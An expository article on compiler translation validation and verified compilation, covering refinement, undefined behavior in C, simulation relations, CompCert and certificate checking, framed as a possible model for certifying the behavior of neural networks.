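# Compiler translation validation as a model for certifying the behavior of learned models

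## Compilers, behavior and what it means to preserve it

A compiler is a program that translates other programs, usually from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions that a processor can execute. Most compilers also optimize, rearranging, merging and deleting parts of the program to make it run faster or take up less space. Compilers have bugs, and the worst of these turn a correct program into a wrong one without any warning. Computer scientists have therefore developed ways to prove that a translation preserves a program's behavior. One of them, translation validation, checks each translation after the compiler has made it. Neural networks raise a similar problem, because training produces an efficient object that nobody can read, and people want guarantees about what it will do. It is an open question how far the compiler methods apply to neural networks, and posing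 it properly requires a precise definition of what a compiler preserves.

### From source to target

A compiler usually translates C into machine instructions in a series of passes, each of which makes one transformation. The program before a transformation is called the source and the program after it is called the target, so the target of one pass is the source of the next. Between passes, the compiler holds the program in an intermediate language, a notation suited more to compilers than to programmers. Some passes translate the program from one language into another, while optimization passes improve it within the same language. Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a C compiler with 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages, even though it optimizes only lightly.

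Heavier optimization can make a program hard to recognize. Leroy (2017), in *The formal verification of compilers*, gives the example of a function that multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products, which takes a single line with a loop in C. He compiled it with every optimization switched on, translated the machine code back into C by hand, and got about thirty lines. The new version handles four pairs per turn of the loop, keeps four running totals instead of one, fetches numbers from memory before they are used, and jumps between separate fragments that handle any leftover pairs. Optimization can also shrink a program. Qiu (2024), in *Compiler Correctness*, shows a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 and compiles to the single instruction "return 55".

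Compilers that rewrite programs on this scale make mistakes. *Formally verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2016) cites a team that spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated C programs. The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler it tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

### What an outsider can record

If "return 55" is a faithful translation of a loop, then faithfulness must depend on what someone outside the program can see, not on the steps the program takes. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) defines observable behavior in terms of events. An event is one call to something outside the program, such as the operating system, together with the values the program passed and the value it got back. A trace is a sequence of events in order. An observable behavior is a trace plus the way the run turns out: the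 program ends with some exit code, runs forever, or "goes wrong" by attempting an operation that has no meaning. A program that loops forever in silence and one that halts at once without printing anything both have empty traces, but their behaviors differ because only the second program ends.

Under this definition, a compiler may shorten `x := 1; x := 2` to `x := 2`, because nobody outside the program sees the intermediate value of `x`. It may not shorten `print(1); print(2)` to `print(2)`, because that changes the output.

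The C standard has its own list of the behavior a compiler must preserve, which Raymond (2024) quotes in *On the limits of time travel in the face of undefined behavior in C*. It covers accesses to "volatile" memory (locations that a programmer has marked as having effects elsewhere, typically because they connect to a hardware device), the contents of files when the program ends, and input and output on interactive devices such as a terminal. Running time and memory use are not on the list. A compiler that had to preserve running time could not make programs faster, but an attacker can still observe running time by measuring it.

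### Equivalence and refinement

B(P) is the set of observable behaviors that a program P can have. Requiring a source program S and its compiled target T to have exactly the same behaviors, B(S) = B(T), is too strict because some languages leave choices to the compiler. In a small C example from Leroy, two functions share a variable x, which starts at 0. Calling `f` adds one to x and returns the new value, and calling `g` subtracts one and returns the new value.

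The value of `f() + g()` in C can depend on which function runs first. Suppose that if `f` runs first, it returns 1 and `g` then returns 0, so the sum is 1. If `g` runs first, it returns −1 and `f` then returns 0, so the sum is −1. C does not fix the order, so the source program has two legal results. Every C compiler chooses one order when it compiles, so the target program has only one. The source and target are therefore not equivalent, even though the compiler has made no error.

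The right requirement is refinement, which means that the source allows every behavior of the target, or B(T) ⊆ B(S). The target may have fewer behaviors than the source but may not have new ones. If the target above returned 0, that would be a bug.

Refinement lets proofs about the source carry over to the target. Suppose somebody has proved that the source meets a specification, expressed as a set Spec of acceptable behaviors. In the example, the specification might be "the result is odd". The proof establishes B(S) ⊆ Spec. If B(T) ⊆ B(S) also holds, then B(T) ⊆ Spec follows, and nobody has to examine the target or redo the proof. The same argument applies to every such specification that the source meets, including those that nobody has written down yet.

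A weaker requirement is that the compiler preserve only the specification that matters for the job. Leroy gives the example of a program whose specification is "print a prime number". If the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, the compiled program meets the specification but does not refine the source. This requirement gives an optimizer more freedom, but it ties the proof to one specification, and changing that specification may require redoing the proof.

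Refinement is also transitive. If the second program refines the first and the third refines the second, then the third refines the first. One can therefore certify a compiler pass by pass, so long as each intermediate language has a precise meaning of its own.

However, the guarantee is only as informative as the source. If the source may do anything, every target refines it. Sources like this are common in C.

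### Undefined behavior

The C standard lets the compiler choose between permitted orders for `f` and `g`, but it leaves the behavior of some other operations undefined. *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft by Svoboda from a study group of the C standards committee, quotes the official definition of undefined behavior as behavior for which the standard "imposes no requirements". Examples include dividing an integer by zero, writing past the end of an array, and signed overflow, where a calculation on signed integers produces a number too large for its type.

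An optimizer can reduce `x := 1 / y; x := 42` to `x := 42`, because the first result is never used. If y is 0, the source goes wrong but the target finishes normally. Read literally, the definition of refinement is violated, because finishing normally was not one of the source's behaviors. Compiler theorists fix the definition either by restricting it to safe sources, meaning those that can never go wrong, or by treating going wrong as permitting any behavior. Either change allows the optimization even when y is 0.

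Signed overflow can make the difference visible in a program's output. GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* gives the example of `(i * 2000) / 1000`, which a compiler may simplify to `i * 2`. With ordinary 32-bit integers and i = 1073742, the product is 2,147,484,000, just above the largest number that fits. On typical hardware it wraps around to a negative number, and the original expression gives −2147483. The simplified one gives 2147484, which happens to be the mathematically correct answer. The compiler is allowed to change the result because signed overflow is undefined. A more serious case is the test `if (x + 1 > x)`, which programmers write to catch overflow before it does damage. Because the test can fail only if overflow occurs, many compilers remove it, as Svoboda notes.

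Language designers leave such behavior undefined mostly for speed. *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011), a post from the LLVM compiler project, gives the example of a loop that counts i from 0 up to and including N. If overflow is undefined, the compiler can assume the loop runs exactly N + 1 times, which allows many loop optimizations. If i wraps around instead, the loop never ends when N is the largest possible integer. The compiler must then allow for that case and can't make those optimizations.

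A target program may drop undefined behavior that the source program had, but it may not add any. The LLVM Project's *LLVM IR Undefined Behavior (UB) Manual* calls the most severe kind, such as division by zero, immediate undefined behavior, and shows how a seemingly harmless change can introduce it. In its example, a function returns 3 / v if a condition c holds and 0 otherwise. Since c is nearly always true, a compiler might compute the division first and then choose between the quotient and 0. But when c is false and v = 0, the target divides by zero where the source returned 0.

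People disagree about whether a compiler may delete output that comes before the fatal operation, such as a message printed before a division by zero. Uecker (2023), in *Taming the Demons*, argued that it may not, using the example of a program that orders the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor and then hits a bug while printing a status report. The C committee accepted his clarifying note for the 2023 edition of the standard. C++ offers no such protection, and the LLVM Project treats removing an earlier print call as legal in its intermediate language. Uecker thinks the practical difference is small, because a compiler usually cannot tell whether a call will return, and so cannot assume that the program will reach the fatal operation.

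Still, "the target refines the source" has a definite meaning only once both languages have been defined. The dialect of C in Leroy's compiler, for example, defines signed overflow as wraparound, which makes the simplification to `i * 2` a bug.

### Three ways to certify a compilation

The most thorough approach is to prove the compiler correct once, for all programs. The theorem is that for every source program S, if the compiler accepts S and outputs T, then T refines S. A compiler with such a proof is called a verified compiler, and the best-known example is CompCert, which compiles C. The theorem rules out wrong code produced without an error message, but it still allows the compiler to reject any program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program satisfies the theorem, and that ordinary testing shows whether a compiler is useful.

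Translation validation, which dates from 1998, checks a compiler's output rather than the compiler itself. A second program, the validator, takes a source program and its translation and accepts them only if it can establish that the translation refines the source. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of programs, so a sound validator will sometimes reject a correct translation. The compiler can then report an error or, in an optimization pass, keep the unoptimized version. The validator may also have bugs, but if someone proves it correct, an unverified compiler that passes all its output through it gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler does. This approach is worthwhile whenever the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler.

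With proof-carrying code, the compiler ships a proof along with the program. The recipient runs a checker on the proof and need not trust the compiler or whoever ran it. In the usual form, the proof shows that the target has some property, such as never touching memory that does not belong to it, without comparing the target with a source. In a variant called credible compilation, the compiler attaches a full proof that the target preserves the behavior of the source.

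Proof assistants and SMT solvers carry out most of the logical reasoning. A proof assistant, such as Rocq (until recently called Coq) or Lean, lets a person build a proof, and its small core checks every step. An SMT solver works automatically. It takes a logical formula about numbers, bits and arrays and decides whether any values satisfy it. Given x + 2y = 10 and x + y = 7, for example, it finds x = 4 and y = 3. It can also run out of time and give no answer. According to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, proof assistants have very expressive logics but need help finding proofs, while automatic provers handle very large problems in a much more limited logic.

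A validator can check a translation by using a solver to search for a counterexample. In an example from Qiu, the source program computes a = x · y, sets x to 1 if j equals 1, and then returns x · y. A faulty optimizer reuses the earlier product and returns a. The validator encodes both programs as formulas, adds the constraints that their inputs are equal and their outputs differ, and passes the formulas and constraints to the solver. The solver can find x = 2, y = 1, j = 1, for which the source returns 1 and the target returns 2. If the solver had shown that no such values exist, it would have proved that the programs return the same output for every input.

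### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is also a program. It takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W, adds another list b, and applies a simple function σ to each result, so that the output is h = σ(Wx + b). The numbers in W and b are the weights (many authors call those in b biases). The numbers in h are the activations, which change with the input while the weights stay fixed. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a language model, the input numbers encode text, and the last layer produces a score for each possible next fragment of text.

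A neural network's weights come from training rather than from a programmer. Engineers choose the layers, fill them with random starting weights, and define a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Training then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes, and repeats this many times. In a large model, each round adjusts billions of weights.

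A small example shows how a network might match a readable program. The absolute value of x is "if x is negative, return −x, otherwise return x". The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the same function. For x = −3, the first term is 0 and the second is 3, and one can check by hand that the network matches the program for all x. But training on examples would more likely produce something close to this network, such as 1.02 · ReLU(x) + 0.97 · ReLU(−x). Its error is tiny for inputs close to zero, but for −100 it returns 97 instead of 100. By the strict definition, this network does not refine the readable program, and anyone who wants a guarantee must first specify how much error is tolerable and on which inputs.

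A compiler starts from source code that somebody wrote and could reason about. If the target refines the source, conclusions about the source also hold for the target, so nobody needs to read the target. Training starts from examples and a loss, so the readable program, if there is one, has to come from somewhere else. This raises the question of whether a guarantee about something people understand can still apply to something an optimizer produced.

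## Simulation relations: matching two programs step by step

The standard way to prove refinement is to compare the two programs one step at a time. Comparing complete runs is rarely practical, because a program can have a different run for every input and some runs never end. Whoever writes the proof chooses a correspondence between the states of the two programs, then shows that it holds at the start, still holds after every step, and guarantees the same result at the end. Such a correspondence is called a simulation relation, and a finite number of checks is enough to prove that it covers runs of any length.

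### States, steps and a square

A state records the point a running program has reached in its code, the values of its variables and the contents of its memory. Leroy models a program as a transition system, which is a set of states and the steps between them. Some states are initial, and some are final and carry an exit code. Each step has a trace of the events it produces. Most steps are silent, meaning their trace is empty. A state that is not final but has no next step is stuck, and represents a program that has gone wrong.

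Let p stand for a state of the source and q for a state of the target. A relation ~ between such states is a simulation relation, in its simplest form, if it meets three conditions:

- **Initial states:** if p and q are the initial states of the two programs, then p ~ q.
- **Steps:** if p ~ q and the source can step from p to p′, then the target can step from q to some q′ with the same events, and p′ ~ q′.
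- **Final states:** if p ~ q and p is final with some exit code, then q is final with the same exit code.

Textbooks draw the condition on steps as a square. The top side is the source step from p to p′, and the bottom side is the target step from q to q′. The left side relates p to q, and the right side relates p′ to q′. The proof starts with the top and left sides and has to supply the other two. The square "commutes" because both paths from p lead to q′, whether one takes the source step before crossing to the target or crosses first and then takes the target step.

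The right side of one square can serve as the left side of the next, so a source run of a thousand steps gives a row of a thousand squares. The bottom edge of that row is a target run with the same events. If the source runs forever, the row continues forever, and so does the target run.

### A loop that multiplies and a loop that adds

This source program adds up 4·i for every i from 0 to n − 1:

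```
sum = 0; i = 0;
while (i < n) { sum = sum + 4*i; i = i + 1; }
return sum;
```

An optimizer might produce this target:

```
total = 0; t = 0; limit = 4*n;
while (t < limit) { total = total + t; t = t + 4; }
return total;
```

The target has no multiplication inside the loop and no variable i. Strength reduction replaces the repeated multiplications with faster additions, and linear function test replacement rewrites the loop's test to use the new variable. *Operator Strength Reduction* (Cooper, Simpson and Vick, 2002) describes both techniques.

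Assume for now that integers have no maximum size, and count one full turn of the loop as a single step. Each program then has three kinds of step: from the start to the loop head (the point where it tests whether to go around again), from the loop head around to itself, and from the loop head to the return. The simulation relation pairs states at the same point in the two programs. At the start, it requires that both have the same n, which neither program changes. At the loop head, it requires three equations:

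total = sum, t = 4·i, limit = 4·n

At the return, it requires only that total = sum. The proof has five obligations:

1. **Initial states.** Both programs start with the same n, so the relation holds.
2. **Entering the loop.** The source sets sum and i to 0. The target sets total and t to 0 and limit to 4·n. All three equations hold, since 0 = 0, 0 = 4·0 and 4·n = 4·n.
3. **Making the same decision.** The target continues if t < limit, which by the equations means 4·i < 4·n. Dividing by 4 gives i < n, the condition under which the source continues. The two programs therefore always continue together or leave together.
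4. **Going around.** The source changes sum to sum + 4·i and i to i + 1. The target changes total to total + t, which equals sum + 4·i, and t to t + 4, which equals 4·(i + 1). The limit stays the same, so all three equations hold again.
5. **Leaving the loop.** Both programs go to their return, where total = sum, so they return the same value.

With n = 3, the limit is 12 and the two programs pass through these values at the loop head:

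| Visit | i | sum | i < 3? | t | total | t < 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | yes | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | yes | 8 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | no | 12 | 12 | no |

Both programs return 12. The table covers a single input, but the five obligations don't depend on a particular value of n, so they establish that the programs return the same value for every n.

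### Where machine integers break the proof

Machine integers have a maximum value. An unsigned 32-bit integer holds values from 0 to 2³² − 1. According to GNU's documentation, unsigned arithmetic in C reliably wraps around, so adding 1 to the largest value gives 0.

Suppose the variables are unsigned and n = 2³⁰. The target computes limit = 4 · 2³⁰ = 2³², which wraps to 0, so its first test, 0 < 0, fails and it returns 0. The source runs the loop 2³⁰ times. Without wraparound its sum would be 2·n·(n − 1), which is 2³¹ times an odd number, so with wraparound it returns 2³¹. Since the two programs return different values, the target does not refine the source.

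Only the third obligation fails under wraparound. The equations still hold, because t + 4 = 4·(i + 1) remains true and both sides of limit = 4·n wrap to the same number. But the third obligation also needs 4·i < 4·n to be equivalent to i < n, and with wraparound the two comparisons can give different results. The optimization is correct for every n below 2³⁰, so tests on small inputs would never expose the problem. A compiler that can prove n < 2³⁰ from the surrounding code can add that fact to the relation and keep the optimization.

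With signed variables, the same n does not make the translation incorrect. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2³¹ − 1. When i reaches 32,768, the source's sum is 2,147,418,112, and adding 4·i takes it past that maximum. Signed overflow is undefined, so the source is stuck and the target may do anything, including return 0. For n from 0 to 32,768, the source finishes without overflow, and 4·n is at most 131,072, so the proof for unlimited integers applies unchanged. GNU uses a similar loop, with 53 in place of 4, to show how compilers exploit undefined overflow in loops.

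The two programs can behave differently when n is negative, however. For any negative n, the source skips the loop and returns 0 without overflowing. But if n = −536,870,913, the product 4·n is below the smallest signed 32-bit integer, so the target overflows. On a processor that wraps, limit becomes 2,147,483,644 and the target enters the loop. The compiler must therefore make the target check that n is positive before it computes the limit.

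### Steps that do not match one for one

The two loops match one for one only because a whole turn counts as a single step. If each instruction is a step, the source performs a multiplication in every turn that has no counterpart in the target. Most compiler passes change the number of steps in some way, so Leroy defines several versions of the step condition. The simplest version, in which one source step corresponds to exactly one target step, is lock-step simulation. The others are looser:

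- In a **"plus" simulation**, one source step corresponds to one or more target steps. This suits a pass that adds instructions, such as those that move values to memory when the processor runs out of registers.
- In an **"option" simulation**, one source step corresponds to one target step or none. This suits a pass that deletes instructions that do nothing.
- In a **"star" simulation**, one source step corresponds to any finite number of target steps, including zero.

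Allowing zero steps without restriction would make the method unsound. Suppose the source is `while (true) {}` and the target halts immediately. We can pair every state of the source with the single state of the target. Each time the source goes around its loop, the target matches the step by taking zero steps. The source never reaches a final state, so the condition on final states holds trivially. All the conditions are therefore met, even though the source runs forever and the target halts. Leroy calls this the infinite stuttering problem.

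The same gap appears when the target moves first and the source has to match it. Chappe points out in *The Sims* that a compiler could then "correctly" translate any program to `while (true) {}`, because the source could stay where it is while the target loops forever without producing any observable events.

The remedy is a measure, which assigns each state of the program that moves first a value from a set with no infinite descending sequence, such as the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, .... Whenever this first program takes a step and the other takes none, the measure must decrease. If the measure is 5, at most five such steps can happen in a row before the other program has to move. Once it moves, the measure may rise to any value. So if the first program runs forever, the other must too. No measure works for `while (true) {}` in the bad examples above, because the loop returns to the same state,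 whose measure would have to be lower than itself.

Suitable measures are often simple. In the source loop, the measure can be 1 just before the multiplication and 0 everywhere else. In *Witnessing Program Transformations*, Namjoshi and Zuck (2013) consider a pass that deletes `skip` statements, which do nothing. Their measure is the distance to the end of each chain of skips. If the source has three skips in a row, the measure falls from 3 to 0 while the target takes no steps. They define the measure on pairs of states, so that either program can take steps while the other takes none.

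According to Chappe, measures of this kind are sufficient for deterministic systems, but some correct matches between nondeterministic systems have no suitable measure. The developers of CompCertTSO, a verified compiler for concurrent C programs, ran into such a case with a pass that removes fences, which are instructions that restrict the order in which a processor's memory accesses take effect. They had to invent another kind of simulation to prove the pass correct.

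### Forward and backward simulation

In a forward simulation, the target has to match each step the source takes. This proves that the target has every behavior of the source, apart from going wrong, but it doesn't directly prove refinement. A backward simulation does, because the source has to match each step the target takes.

A forward simulation does not, in general, rule out extra behavior in the target program. Suppose the source prints 1 and the target prints either 1 or 2 at random. A forward simulation exists because the target can always match the source by printing 1, but the target can also print 2, which the source never does.

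Compiler proofs nevertheless use forward simulations where possible, because these are easier to construct. Suppose a compiler turns `sum = sum + 4*i` into one instruction that computes 4·i and another that adds the result to sum. A forward proof starts at the source statement and follows both instructions to the end. A backward proof must also account for the state between the two instructions, which corresponds to no source state. It must also show that the target never gets stuck when the source is safe, whereas a forward proof already matches every source step with a continuation in the target.

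If the target is deterministic and the source is safe, a forward simulation is enough to show that the target does only what the source allows. The simulation shows that if the source has a behavior B, the target has it too. Since a deterministic target has only one behavior, that behavior must be B. In the 4·i loop, for example, the target has only one possible run for each n, so if that run matches the source's, the target cannot produce a different answer.

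Programs that read input need a more careful definition of "deterministic", because their next step depends on what they receive. CompCert's *Module Smallstep*, part of the compiler's machine-checked proof, requires the target to be "determinate", meaning that it can take two different steps from the same state only if the outside world gives different answers. The source must be "receptive", meaning that if it can continue after one answer, it can continue after any other possible answer. Otherwise, the target might receive an answer for which the source has no matching step.

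Under these conditions, CompCert converts any forward simulation into a backward one. The main difficulty is that the forward relation leaves out target states in the middle of a sequence of instructions. The conversion adds these states to the relation, together with a count of the target steps that remain. If the sequence is silent, the source takes its step first and then waits for the target to finish. If the sequence includes an event, the source waits to take its step until the target produces that event. The count falls with each target step while the source waits, so it serves as the measure.

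This shortcut is not always available. In the earlier example of `f() + g()`, the source has two legal results and the target has only one, so no forward simulation exists because the target cannot match the source's other result. A pass that chooses the order of evaluation therefore needs a direct backward proof. Programs with several threads are also difficult, because the threads can interleave in many orders even after compilation.

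### Chaining simulations

Simulation relations can be chained, just as refinement can. Suppose one pass turns program A into program B and another turns B into C. If R is a simulation relation between A and B, and Q is one between B and C, then chaining them gives a simulation relation between A and C. It pairs a state a of A with a state c of C whenever some state b of B satisfies both a R b and b Q c.

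This new relation meets all the conditions. The initial states of A and C correspond because both correspond to the initial state of B. If A steps from a to a′, then R guarantees matching steps of B from b to some b′, and Q guarantees matching steps of C from c to some c′. All three programs produce the same events, and the new relation holds between a′ and c′ because both correspond to b′. If a is final, then b is final with the same exit code, and so is c.

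The measure requires more care, because C may stand still for two reasons. The proof in CompCert pairs the measure for Q with the measure for R, in that order, and compares pairs in dictionary order. If B stands still, the measure for R falls and the measure for Q stays the same, so the pair falls. If B moves but C stands still, the measure for Q falls. The measure for R may then rise, but it comes second, so the pair still falls. The pair cannot fall forever, because the measure for Q can fall only finitely many times, and between those falls the measure for R can also fall only finitely many times.

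Repeating this argument covers a chain of any length. The guarantee does not weaken as the chain grows, because each pass preserves events and exit codes exactly. If each pass were allowed a small error, the errors from fourteen passes might add up to a large one.

Splitting a transformation can also make a difficult proof manageable. Compilers often move a computation out of a loop when its result is the same in every iteration. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination and loop-invariant code*, do this with two simpler transformations. The first puts a copy of the loop's first iteration before the loop, changing `while (c) { b }` to `if (c) { b; while (c) { b } }`. The second finds values in the loop that the copied iteration has already computed, and reuses them. Both have lock-step proofs, and neither proof requires reasoning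 about the whole history of the loop.

Thibault, Lenormand and Hriţcu (2025) report a similar experience in *Nanopass Back-Translation of Call-Return Trees for Mechanized Secure Compilation Proofs*. They needed to prove the correctness of a procedure that turns records of attacks on compiled programs into source code that behaves the same way. Their earlier attempts used one large translation and failed, but they succeeded after dividing it into small passes, each with its own forward simulation.

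### Relations in practice

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, represents a simulation relation as a short table, because a program can have too many states to list every related pair. Each entry gives a point in the source, a point in the target, and equations between the variables of the two programs at those points. The relation for the 4·i loop has three entries, for the start, the loop head and the return.

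To check an entry, one assumes its equations and follows both programs forward until they reach another pair of points in the table. One then checks that they take corresponding paths under the same conditions and that the new pair's equations hold. The table needs enough entries for this process to stop, which in practice means at least one for each loop.

Necula works through a loop that writes g·i + 3 into position i of an array. The optimized version reads g from memory once, before the loop starts, and keeps a running value r that starts at 3 and increases by g each iteration. The checker has to show that the central equation, r = g·i + 3, still holds after one iteration, so that r + g = g·(i + 1) + 3. This follows from algebra, but the proof also requires that writing to the array cannot change g. The compiler assumes this because the array and g are separate variables, and Necula's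 validator makes the same assumption. The assumption could be false if i ran past the end of the array, but writing there is undefined behavior in C.

Other passes need different relations. For the pass that copies the first iteration of a loop, Monniaux and Six require both programs to have the same register values and memory, and they map each instruction in the new code to the one it was copied from. When a compiler deletes assignments whose results are never used, Namjoshi and Zuck require the two programs to agree only on the "live" variables, which the program may still read before overwriting.

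Choosing the relation is the hard part. The Hasp Project's *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024) describes it as the core of a simulation proof. A relation can be true and still be too weak. In the 4·i example, total = sum holds at the loop head on every visit, for every n, but alone it fails the step condition. It permits a pair of states that the programs never reach together, with i = 1, t = 8 and total = sum = 0. From there, the source adds 4 while the target adds 8. The proof also needs the equations t = 4·i and limit = 4·n.

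A failed check can therefore mean either that the compiler made a mistake or that the relation leaves out a fact the proof needs. In the unsigned example, a solver checking the third obligation could find the counterexample i = 0, t = 0, limit = 0 and n = 2³⁰. The programs do reach those states on their first visit to the loop head, so the translation is wrong.

Checking a proposed relation requires answering a finite number of questions about loop-free code, which an SMT solver can often do. No general procedure can find the relation, because program equivalence is undecidable. Namjoshi and Zuck proved that a suitable relation always exists for a correct translation between deterministic programs, provided that each program also records its initial state. But their construction pairs the intermediate states of two runs only if the runs match at the beginning and the end, so using it requires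 already knowing that the translation is correct.

A person can write a workable relation as part of a proof about the compiler, a tool can try to infer it by comparing the two programs, or the compiler can supply it. Writing the proof by hand takes a lot of work even when the transformation is simple. Monniaux and Six cite CompCert's inlining pass, which replaces calls to a function with the body of that function. The pass has about 560 lines of code, and its proof has about 2,100.

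The compiler can often supply the relation, because it had to analyze the program before changing it. In the loop-copying pass, unverified code produces both the new program and the map back to the old one. A small verified checker then compares each new instruction with its original and confirms that the instructions that follow them also correspond. If either the program or the map is wrong, the checker rejects the result.

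## Verified compilers and what must still be trusted

The developers of CompCert proved a simulation for each pass between C and assembly language, then joined the proofs into one theorem about the whole compiler. Rocq has checked every step. With S for the source and T for the target, the theorem is:

If compile(S) = OK(T) and S is safe, then B(T) ⊆ B(S).

"OK" means that the compiler finished without reporting an error. "Safe" means that no possible run of S reaches undefined behavior. CompCert does not check that S is safe, so the programmer needs other evidence. Leroy mentions two sources, a proof about the source program or a static analysis, which examines code without running it.

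Taken literally, this version gives no guarantee for a program that writes past the end of an array on one rare input, even when the program runs on other inputs. The current compiler's theorem is stronger. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states it as a backward simulation in which the target must match the source until the source reaches undefined behavior, after which the target may do anything. A program that prints a warning and then divides by zero must therefore print the warning after compilation. Uecker wanted this protection for earlier output in C generally.

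### From C to assembly

CompCert has 16 proved passes and 10 intermediate languages, according to its website. The proof covers compilation from an abstract syntax tree, the structure a parser builds from a program's text, to a similar tree for assembly language.

The early passes split compound expressions into separate steps in a fixed order. For example, `a[i++] = f(x)` calls a function, changes `i` and writes to an array, so CompCert makes each of these a separate step. The middle passes work on RTL (register transfer language), a graph of simple instructions that can use any number of variables. Most optimizations happen in these passes, where CompCert replaces calls with function bodies, computes constants in advance, reuses earlier results and deletes computations that nothing depends on. The late passes assign variables to the processor's registers, arrange the graph as a list of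 instructions, lay out the memory that each function call needs, and produce assembly.

The pass that fixes the order of evaluation has a direct backward proof, as the `f() + g()` example requires. Each later pass has a forward simulation. CompCert chains these into a single forward simulation that ends at assembly, then converts it into a backward simulation. The conversion requires determinism, which Leroy found particularly easy to prove for single-threaded assembly. Chaining the converted simulation with the backward proof for evaluation order gives the theorem.

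### Size, speed and use

The first version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years, spread over five years. By version 3.17, the part that compiles C for x86-64 processors had grown to 149,038 lines. Wang and colleagues estimate the total effort at several dozen person-years.

Programs compiled with CompCert are reasonably fast. On PowerPC processors, CompCert's developers found them at least twice as fast as unoptimized code from GCC, the standard free C compiler, but about 10% slower than code from GCC 4 at its lowest optimization level and 20% slower than at its highest. Wang and colleagues compared CompCert with the much newer GCC 15.2. On 29 test programs, GCC's versions took about 20% less time. On larger programs, which they mostly timed only once, the difference ranged from 1% for the database SQLite to 54% for a simulation of particle transport. CompCert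 lacks aggressive loop optimizations, which slows numerical programs the most.

In March 2026, CompCert qualified for use on a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. According to CompCert's project news, this was the first time that using a compiler could count toward the certification of critical avionics software. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, did the work with guidance from Airbus. CompCert 3.18 came out in August.

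### Proving the checker instead of the pass

In some of CompCert's passes, an unproved program translates code S into code T, and a validator that has been proved correct accepts or rejects the result. The proof shows that if validate(S, T) = true, then T refines S. The guarantee is therefore as strong as for a proved pass, however many bugs the unproved program has.

CompCert has used this design for register allocation since version 2.0, in 2013. An RTL function may use hundreds of variables, but an x86-64 processor has only 16 general-purpose registers. The allocator decides which variables can share a register and which must be stored in memory. Checking an assignment is much easier than finding a good one. Suppose an allocator puts both v and w in register r1, and the program sets v to 1, sets w to 2 and adds them. Working backward from the addition, the validator finds that r1 must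 hold both values at once. Setting w overwrites v, so the validator rejects the assignment.

This design also makes the allocator easy to replace. When Wang and colleagues moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean, AI agents wrote a new allocator of about 1,600 lines. Nobody had to prove the allocator correct, because the existing validator checks its output.

Instruction scheduling is another suitable case. It reorders instructions so that the processor has something to do while it waits for a slow one. In 2008, Tristan and Leroy, in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators*, built and proved validators for two kinds of scheduling. Here is a small example, with the source on the left and the target on the right:

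```
a = load(p);        a = load(p);
b = a + 1;          c = x * y;
c = x * y;          b = a + 1;
```

The validator runs both versions on symbols instead of numbers. If p₀, x₀ and y₀ are the starting values of p, x and y, both versions end with a = load(p₀), b = load(p₀) + 1 and c = x₀ · y₀, so the validator accepts the change. If the scheduler had moved `b = a + 1` to the top, b would be a₀ + 1, where a₀ is the starting value of a, and the validator would reject the change.

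The validator must compare more than final values. Both `x = 1` and `x = x / 0; x = 1` end by setting x to 1, but the second crashes at the division. The validator therefore also records which operations each version performs, and requires the source to perform every operation that the target does.

The simpler kind of scheduling reorders instructions only within the stretch of code between one branch and the next. Trace scheduling moves them across branches and has to insert extra copies so that every path still executes them. To check it, Tristan and Leroy converted the original and scheduled programs into trees that show each path separately. As with the scheduler, they proved a checker for the converter's output correct rather than the converter itself. The whole project took one person-year and about 11,000 lines, two thirds of them proof. Its theorem is weaker than CompCert's because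 it covers only programs that terminate.

### When checking is cheaper than proving

Tristan and Leroy point out that validation can save work even when the validator is no simpler than the pass. Programmers can write the unproved pass in any language and use methods that occasionally fail, and one validator can serve several optimizations.

Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, measured the difference between two versions of the same optimizations, both written by an AI coding agent. One version had a full correctness proof. The other produced a certificate with each translation, describing how the original and translated programs correspond. A checker that had been proved correct then examined the certificate.

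| Optimization | Agent's time, with certificates | Agent's time, with proof | Lines of proof added for the proved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 4,348 |
| The same, plus removing unused assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 8,158 |
| Computing constants in advance | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 6,131 |

The versions with certificates needed no new proofs, but the agent spent almost four more hours improving the checker and updating its proof. If that work counts toward checking, proving took about four times as much effort as checking, instead of roughly ten. Both figures leave out the effort of building the original checker. The optimizations were also simple and written for a small language similar to Fortran.

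Checking also takes time on every compilation. When the agent's compiler computed constants in one small benchmark, the check took about a hundred times as long as the optimization, and the proved version was faster overall. But on the benchmark that took longest to compile, the checked version was almost ten times faster. The agent had chosen slower algorithms for the proved version because they were easier to reason about.

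When a checker rejects a correct optimization, the compiler can keep the old program, but a pass that translates into another language has no such fallback. Rinard's *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a compiler designed accordingly, with full proofs for the passes that change language and a proved checker for the optimizations.

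### The trusted base

CompCert's theorem relates two syntax trees under formal definitions of C and assembly language. Several things outside the theorem must also be right before the program on a real computer behaves as its author intended:

- **The language definitions.** The definition of assembly must match the processor, and the definition of C must match what programmers assume.
- **The front end.** CompCert's developers added a proved parser in 2014 and a proved type checker in 2015, but the path from C text to syntax tree still includes unproved steps. CompCert can print the simplified program so that people can inspect it.
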